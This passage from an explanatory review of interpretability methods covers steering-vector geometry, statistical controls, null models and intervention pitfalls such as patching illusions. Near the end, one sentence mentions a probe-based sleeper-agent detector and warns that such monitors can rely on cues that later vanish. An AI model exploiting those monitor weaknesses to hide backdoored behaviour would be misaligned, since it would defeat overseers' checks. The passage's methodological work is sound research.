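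Within the three tasks, however, the correlations were only −0.152, −0.099 and 0.253. The strong negative trend came from differences between the tasks. The antonym vectors worked, with an accuracy of 0.573 on their own templates, and had fairly low cosines with one another. The capitalisation vectors never worked and the sentiment vectors rarely did (accuracy 0.021), but the vectors within each of these tasks were often very similar.

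Four made-up pairs show how this happens:

| Task | Cosine | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Working | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Broken | 0.8 | 0.00 |
| Broken | 0.9 | 0.02 |

Within each task, the pair with the higher cosine transfers better. But across all four pairs, the correlation between cosine and accuracy is −0.92, because the broken task has both the highest cosines and the lowest accuracies.

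Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*, where a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups. In the base model, the trend mostly disappeared, though two of the three within-task correlations stayed slightly negative. In the chat version, it reversed fully, with a pooled correlation of −0.361 and positive correlations within all three tasks.

The same mixture produced most of the apparent disagreements between geometry and behaviour. Of 438 pairs with a cosine above 0.80 and an accuracy below 0.40, 428 came from the two tasks whose vectors didn't work. Nadaf suspects, but didn't directly test, that these vectors were similar because they captured the formatting that the templates shared instead of the task. If so, a high cosine between vectors from different prompts can be a sign that the extraction failed.

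The task itself doesn't seem to have caused the failure, because capitalisation vectors in the later study reached an accuracy of 0.413 in the same base model. With 12 tasks instead of three, the pooled correlations shrank to between −0.20 and 0.13.

### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors with one effect

The table of toy vectors has two orthogonal directions with the same effect. A language model can have hundreds. Nadaf cites a 2024 experiment in which Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Alex Turner found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that each made a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B, respond with computer code.

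The experiment began with one vector that had this effect when added at layer 8. Gradient descent then found a second vector that was constrained to be orthogonal to the first but produced similar activations at layer 16. Each further vector had to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

The first-order formula allows many mutually orthogonal vectors to each have a sizeable effect, provided they are long enough. The squared cosines between g and these vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 of them have the same cosine with g, that cosine is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. The original vector had a length of 7, while the new ones needed lengths of up to about 20. At length 20, a cosine of 0.035 gives the same first-order effect as a cosine of 0.10 at length 7. When Goldman-Wetzler and Turner shortened some of the new vectors to length 7, the model stopped writing code.

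The formula can't be the whole explanation, though. It predicts that the average of several vectors with the same effect will also have that effect, because it changes the score by the average of their individual changes. But the average of the first 20 vectors had no coding effect until the researchers lengthened it again. At these lengths, the network's response is no longer proportional to the added vector.

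Given this result, we can't assume that orthogonal directions have different effects, and it is risky to treat a steering vector as the only direction for a concept. But the result doesn't mean that the model has 800 separate features for code, because the search looked for any vector with the right downstream effect, including vectors that might never occur in normal use.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) makes that second point more generally. In tests on two models and five traits, orthogonal changes to a steering vector and different extraction methods gave vectors whose effects on behaviour the researchers couldn't tell apart. To first order, adding any vector w with g · w = 0 leaves a score with gradient g unchanged. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the vectors that leave 100 such scores unchanged span at least 3,996 dimensions. If w is orthogonal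 to the original steering vector and three times as long, adding it gives a vector whose cosine with the original is only 0.32.

The paper concludes that success at steering can't show which direction represents the concept, though it doesn't dispute that steering works. Joshi and colleagues similarly distinguish finding a "control handle" on a concept from finding the variable the model uses. They would want evidence that the vector also works on other kinds of input and that its effects combine properly with the rest of the model's computation.

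### Interactions in later layers

If two directions are orthogonal, removing an activation's component along one leaves its component along the other unchanged, but this is guaranteed only at the layer where the removal happens.

Suppose an activation is (2, 3) and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, giving (2, 5). If a researcher sets the first coordinate to zero before that layer, the input is (0, 3) and the output is also (0, 3). Changing the first coordinate has changed the second coordinate of the output from 5 to 3, even though the two axes are at right angles.

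In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) took two exactly orthogonal directions in real models, removed one from the activations, and measured the cosine between the activations and the other direction at every layer. On 128 prompts, removing either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions λ and μ meet it over a set of layers if, at every one of those layers,

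cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ removed, λ)

cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ removed, μ)

where x is the activation, and the removal applies throughout the network so that its effects can build up. By adding a penalty for violating these equations, Wollschläger and colleagues found directions in Gemma 2 2B that barely affected each other.

This is a better test than checking for a right angle because it includes the later layers. It has a small drawback, which is that the cosine with a direction can change even when the activation's component along that direction doesn't. For example, setting the first coordinate of (3, 4) to zero leaves the second coordinate at 4 but raises the cosine with the second axis from 0.8 to 1, because the activation gets shorter. This hardly matters in a large model, where a single direction usually accounts for little of an activation's length. If the cosine with the removed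 direction is 0.1, the length falls by only 0.5%.

A more important limit is that the definition covers only activations, not outputs. Two directions can have no effect on each other and still both raise the same score, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do when the score's gradient is (1, 1). Wollschläger and colleagues found several representationally independent directions that all influenced one behaviour. They interpret these as separate mechanisms, which fits the evidence that removing several had a larger effect than removing one.

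*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tests whether two directions affect a model's output independently. Both are related to grounding, a model's tendency to base its answers on the text it has been given. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the cosine between them was 0.146, which is small but 5.7 standard deviations above chance. The researchers considered near-orthogonality weak evidence of independence, so they steered along one direction while continually removing the other.

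The steering still worked in three of four cases. In the smaller model, it lowered the grounding score from 0.754 to 0.470. The exception was an attempt to raise the score in the same model, where the change from 0.504 to 0.547 wasn't statistically significant. Removing the second direction had already raised the score from 0.467 to 0.504, which may have left less room for improvement. That earlier increase also means that both directions can change the same score, although the effect of one mostly survives without the other.

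### Features that look separate until someone steers them

Two features can also look separate because they are active on different inputs. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that are separate in this sense also have separate effects when steered. They used a grammar to generate sentences with four labelled properties: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment and subject area. They examined several kinds of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

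On recorded activations, the SAE features looked well separated, since most were informative about only one property. Each property was spread over many features, however, and predicting it as well as possible generally took about ten of them. If these results carried over to steering, changing one feature might affect its own property only weakly, but it should not affect the others.

For each value of a property, such as "past tense", Mueller and colleagues chose the feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They set that feature to five times its highest recorded value and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every property. This change moved the intended property in the expected direction, but it often moved unrelated ones too.

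The *selectivity* score divides the effect on the intended value by the total effect on all values of other properties. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across SAEs and models. Even when the score is below 1, steering can change the intended value more than a typical unrelated value, because the total covers seven to nine unrelated values. At 0.25, steering changes a typical unrelated value about half as much as the intended one, and at 0.84, about 15% as much. Some individual features scored much higher than the average, so selective steering was possible for some properties.

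Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. They take this as evidence that the features operate in separate subspaces. But the first-order formula gives the same result for any two vectors, whatever their angle:

g · (u₁ + u₂) = g · u₁ + g · u₂

The result shows that the model responded almost linearly to these changes, which helps predict the effect of combining them. It can't show that the features occupy different subspaces, because even two copies of the same vector would pass this test.

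Their main conclusion doesn't depend on that interpretation. Each feature can affect several properties on its own, so features can fail to be selective even when their effects add up. Interactions between features therefore don't explain the side effects, and a method that prevents interactions won't necessarily remove the side effects.

### What an angle is worth

Angles predict behaviour better in some settings. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) uses the similarity between concept directions to predict errors on inputs that combine several concepts. Most of the similarity measures it tested predicted errors in most settings. The most reliable was cumulative coherence, which measures the overlap among a whole group of features. This resembles the toy model of superposition, where more overlap means more interference. It is also easier to predict that two concepts will interfere somehow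 than to predict how steering one will change a particular score.

Making directions more orthogonal may also reduce interference between features. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a training penalty that favoured orthogonal features had this effect when researchers intervened. The result supports orthogonality as a training aim, but the evidence still came from the interventions.

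A cosine well above chance is therefore a reason to check for a side effect and a weak reason to expect one with the same sign, but it gives little idea of the size. A cosine near zero is even weaker evidence that there is no side effect, because most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Directions that are exactly orthogonal at one layer can also still interact in the next or change the same output. A different inner product, such as the causal one, changes which directions count as orthogonal, but the side effect still depends on a gradient that the angle between two steering vectors doesn't measure.

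## What would make a geometric claim credible?

A geometric pattern is good evidence for a learned feature only if the pattern would have been different without that feature. Researchers can check this by repeating the measurement on a control that lacks the feature but is otherwise similar. They need several controls because each one rules out a different alternative explanation.

### The controls as a procedure

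Before measuring anything, researchers should write down the claim, the model, the layer, the token position and the inputs, and say what result would count against the claim. They can then work through these controls:

| Control | What to do | Alternative it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Draw directions evenly from the whole space and measure again | High dimension alone produces the result |
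| Covariance-matched directions | Draw directions that favour the same axes as the activations | A few dominant directions produce the result |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random and refit everything | The method finds structure in any labels |
| Untrained weights | Run the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights | The structure comes from the inputs or the architecture |
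| Word-frequency baseline | Replace each activation with the word's frequency, or compare equally common words | The pattern reflects how common the words are |
| Positive control | Run the test on a feature known to be present | The test can't detect such a feature at all |
| Held-out data | Fit on some inputs and measure on others | The method has fitted noise in one sample |
| New seeds and models | Repeat with other random seeds and other networks | The result is peculiar to one run or one network |

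A result can pass one control and fail another. For example, two subspaces can overlap more than random directions do, but less than covariance-matched directions do.

The positive control is the only control in the table that guards against false negatives. It matters most when a researcher claims that a feature is missing, or when the null distribution is so close to the maximum possible score that no real feature could exceed it.

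### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with a language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They correlated each principal component in each layer with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance, although the network had not been trained.

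The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant after a correction. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network preserves some information about a sentence's words.

The paper separates four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result varies with the seed, dataset or settings, or nobody has corrected for the number of tests.
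- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher describes a curve with one direction.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch with the claim:** the researcher measures one thing and claims another, such as reporting that a probe can read a property as evidence that the network computes it.

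The random BERT combines the first and last of these.

To guard against such results, the paper proposes a test against randomised networks. Researchers run the full analysis on the trained network and on B networks with random weights, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

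The researchers applied this test to three probing tasks, using 100 randomised networks for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed, and their advantage over the random networks was much smaller than their advantage over a simple baseline.

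The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. Here the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones. The trained layers therefore improve the linear prediction of location, but most of its accuracy comes from the embeddings.

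The sentiment probe's accuracy can't show whether BERT has learned anything about sentiment, because individual words reveal so much about a sentence's sentiment. A better test would use sentences whose sentiment depends on how the words combine, such as "not bad at all".

### When 141 hypotheses meet stricter nulls

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is nothing to find, so someone who tests 141 false hypotheses should expect about seven to pass. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/141, or about 0.00035. To get a p-value that small with the formula above, a researcher would need at least 2,819 random networks. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted findings instead of the chance of getting any false positives.

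*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a screen of exactly this size. The main model was scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and some tests compared it with a similar model, Geneformer. A language model proposed the hypotheses, wrote and ran the experiments, and used the results to choose the next ones. Most tests asked whether the arrangement of gene vectors reflects known biology, such as which genes regulate which.

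Several findings looked strong until Kendiukhov changed the null model. In this table, a "gain" is an increase in AUROC when telling regulatory pairs of genes from other pairs:

| Finding | First result | Under a stricter null |
|---|---|---|
| Gene vectors form loops | Significant in 35 of 36 tests (12 layers, three tissue datasets) | Significant in 0 of 24 tests |
| Distances along the cloud of genes help identify regulatory pairs | Gain of 0.017, significant in all three datasets | Gain of 0.008, no longer significant in two of the three |
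| A curvature measure helps identify regulatory pairs | Average gain of 0.079, positive in all 24 tests | Beat the null in 0 of 6 groups of tests |

The first null for the loops shuffled each coordinate separately across genes. Real activations have correlated coordinates, so beating this null shows little more than some structure in the activations. The stricter null linked each gene to its nearest neighbours, then rewired the links at random while keeping each gene's number of links. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on which genes are neighbours.

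This null may be too strict, though. Random rewiring breaks up the small triangles that normally fill in a loop, so a rewired graph can have many loops of its own. Failing to beat this null therefore doesn't show that the original loops are unimportant.

The stricter null for distances is easier to interpret. Genes that are active in the same cells tend to have similar vectors whether or not one regulates the other, so Kendiukhov shuffled the regulatory labels only among pairs with similar levels of joint activity. About half of the gain disappeared, so joint activity probably accounted for much of it.

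About 40 of the 141 hypotheses had results in the expected direction, roughly 27 beat their main null, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest audit, which required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every null. In the audit's own test, the average margin was positive for immune tissue and negative for both lung datasets.

Twenty-seven is well above the seven expected by chance, but the comparison is rough because the hypotheses weren't independent. The system built later ones on earlier successes and tested them on the same data, and one measure of local curvature became the baseline for nearly everything after it. Some p-values also depend on assumptions as well as counts. Kendiukhov reports a p-value of 0.006 for loops in one layer, but each loop test used 20 shuffles, and counting alone can't give a value below 0.048 with that many.

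The most robust finding came from combining clusters of gene vectors with a database that records whether one gene activates or represses another. The gain was 0.094, and the results beat their nulls in all 22 tests. But the database supplies biological knowledge, so the gain doesn't measure what the model has learned. Adding more databases raised the gain to 0.134, but the results no longer beat their nulls. A larger effect can therefore be weaker evidence if the null also rises.

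Kendiukhov reports the failures along with the successes. A reader who saw only the best 15 results couldn't tell how many attempts it took to find them.

### A modest claim about moral knowledge

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined how the OLMo models arrange six moral concerns from Moral Foundations Theory in psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, a probe learned to separate moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length, grammar and topic. The probe's weights served as the direction for that concern.

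Each probe had 64 training sentences in 2,048 dimensions, so it could have separated them along many different directions. Reblitz-Richardson retrained every probe on 200 random resamples of its data and treated a direction as stable if the retrained directions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. In OLMo-2 1B, this held for layers 6 to 15, with one marginal exception, and the main claims about angles cover only those layers. However, a single language model wrote nearly all the sentences, and resampling can't reveal any quirk they share.

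The six moral directions had an average cosine of about 0.26. To test whether any six concepts would give this result, Reblitz-Richardson built probes in the same way for sentiment, tense, topic and three other non-moral properties. Their average cosine was 0.013, but it rose to 0.53 when they shared one set of neutral sentences. Similarly, language directions have a cosine of about 0.5 by default when they share a language.

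The paper therefore claims that the moral directions share something that this non-moral set lacks, and says that the shared part could be emotion rather than morality. The comparison is also uneven, because tense and topic have little to do with each other, while care and fairness are both moral concerns. Six related non-moral categories, such as six sports, would be a fairer comparison.

Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and the other three foundations form a second. The directions showed no sign of this grouping, with p-values from 0.40 to 0.80 across layers. But there are only ten ways to split six items into two groups of three, so the p-value could not have been below 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson therefore reports "no evidence" for the grouping and does not claim that it is absent.

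A repeat with the same seed for every probe also exposed a false pattern. In an earlier run, the average cosine had jumped between about 0.38 and 0.28 during training, with spikes at regular intervals. The pattern came from differences in the random numbers used to train the probes, and it disappeared in the repeat.

The low cosines between the directions rule out a collapse into one moral direction. The paper's argument from their five effective dimensions does not, because the calculation first subtracts the average direction. Six directions with pairwise cosines of 0.99 would still span five dimensions after that step.

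The paper also reports positive cosines in a second, independently written set of moral scenarios. But it compared all of these scenarios with the same set of neutral sentences, which produces positive cosines even for unrelated concepts. Cosines between directions from the two datasets were also positive, from 0.07 to 0.21. Comparing care in one dataset with loyalty in the other would show whether this overlap is specific to each concern or common to moral text in general.

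Reblitz-Richardson calls the geometry "descriptive of the representation" and treats a few steering and ablation tests as preliminary because they lacked random-direction controls. The abstract is less carefully worded, stating that the model "represents moral tension itself", although the paper attributes much of the difference between dilemmas and single concerns to writing style.

### What intervention adds

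Joshi and colleagues use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to match claims with evidence. Observations show whether two things occur together, and interventions show whether changing one changes the other. Counterfactual claims are about what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether the model would have refused a given request if one activation had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next level up.

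A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with what each paper's method could establish. About half of the claims could be read as going further than the evidence supported. That estimate depends on how the study classified common verbs such as "encodes", which an author may not mean causally.

Interventions can also distinguish between explanations that fit ordinary behaviour equally well. In a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two internal units, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Ablating either unit leaves the output correct because the other is enough. A researcher who looks for the smallest part that reproduces the behaviour can therefore conclude that only A matters or that only B matters.

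Setting A to 1 when X is 0 makes the output 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that uses only A in the same way, leaving the one that uses both. A question is *identifiable* if the possible evidence would leave just one answer, apart from differences that don't matter, such as the order we list the units in.

Adding interventions can never increase the number of explanations that fit exactly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between those that remain. Joshi and colleagues point out that even if changing one component is enough to alter behaviour, that component may not be necessary, and changing others may have the same effect.

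### A patch can open an unused pathway

Interventions can also create an effect that the network doesn't normally have. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this happens when researchers patch a single direction.

Suppose an activation's first coordinate is 2 for one kind of input and −2 for another, but later layers ignore it. They respond to the second coordinate, which is always 0. A researcher patches along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, replacing the component of (−2, 0) in that direction with that of (2, 0). This gives (0, 2), which changes the output, even though the second coordinate was 0 for both inputs.

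The patch works because the diagonal combines two directions, so variation in the one that has no effect on the output changes the other, which does affect the output but otherwise never varies. Copying the whole activation would give (2, 0) and leave the output unchanged. An effect that appears when patching part of a component but not when patching the entire component is therefore a warning sign.

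Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 on a task where the model must name who receives something. If Mary and John go to a shop and John hands over some milk, the answer is Mary. Using DAS, they found a direction inside an MLP layer that seemed to store the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer hardly contributes to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks against the known mechanism. The risk is higher in MLP layers because the next weight matrix ignores many directions in their hidden layer.

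Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so even a sound explanation can include such directions.

Their main example is a network with hidden values (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1), where the third value clearly carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues' test keeps only the part of a direction that affects the output, then checks whether patching still works. When x changes from 1 to 5, patching the third value changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the part that the test keeps gives 1.8. The test would therefore reject the correct direction.

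That figure depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length. Scaled back to length 1, the readable part gives 5, and so does the readable part of the misleading direction. Wu and colleagues say rescaling makes the problem worse, but in this network the test accepts both directions with rescaling and rejects both without it, so it can't separate them. This may not hold for networks with many outputs.

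Wu and colleagues also question how strong the effect is in GPT-2. Patching the MLP directions gave the predicted answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while the model is normally right 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had measured the change in the gap between the two names' logits, which can shrink substantially without changing the answer. The low accuracy weakens the GPT-2 example, but the mathematical argument about unused pathways still holds.

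### Activations the network never produces

The patched activation (0, 2) is also unlike anything in the original data, where the second coordinate is always 0. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how common this is. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

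Three existing methods all produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than two natural samples differed from each other: adding a difference between averages, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and a version of DAS.

The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. It can also be harmless for a claim about the final output but mislead someone studying the layers in between. It is dangerous when it activates a pathway the network doesn't normally use, because the output may then match the hypothesis for the wrong reason.

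Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the difference between the two without lowering the accuracy of the intervention. In small artificial tasks, it also improved performance on unfamiliar inputs. They call this an initial step, partly because the penalty reduces harmless differences as well as harmful ones.

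### A flexible map can fit a random network

DAS uses a rotation, but the general theory allows any reversible transformation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for it if the transformation is unrestricted. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. Each activation then identifies its input, so a transformation can rearrange the activations to suit the algorithm.

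Their experiments show that training can find such transformations in practice. They ran the task with Mary and John on Pythia models and tested an algorithm that stores the order of the names. Non-linear transformations gave the predicted answer for 100% of swaps on held-out data, even in models with random weights. These transformations also worked well in small trained models that couldn't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, rotations came close to perfect accuracy only after full training.

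Limiting DAS to rotations makes the test more demanding, but it also assumes that features are linear. A rotation may miss a variable that the network stores in a curved region, but a more flexible transformation may find one that the network doesn't store. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow.

Researchers can at least run the same search on an untrained network and report the difference. They can also test predictions the search wasn't trained on, as the month-addition study did by moving activations between calendar questions and plain sums.

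### What geometry can settle without intervention

Claims that are only about where activations lie don't require an intervention. Geometry can establish that the months form a ring in a given layer for given prompts, or that the ring becomes rounder from layer to layer. It can also show that a theory of word co-occurrence predicts the shape of a curve better than the alternatives do. Researchers making any of these claims have to specify the null model.

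Geometry can also show that a property can be read from a network's activations, which is enough for a monitor like the sleeper-agent detector. Researchers should test such a monitor under the conditions where people will use it, because a probe can rely on a cue that later disappears.

Geometry can refute some claims. If two inputs produce exactly the same activation at some point in the network, the network can't distinguish them at that point, as with "pen" in two sentences that are identical up to that word. One reliable exception also disproves the claim that all features of a certain kind are orthogonal.

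In the final layer, geometry can determine an effect on the output, because the logits are inner products of that layer's activations with the unembedding vectors. For earlier layers, claims about what the network uses, how many dimensions it needs, or how it reaches an answer require interventions, and those interventions need their own controls.
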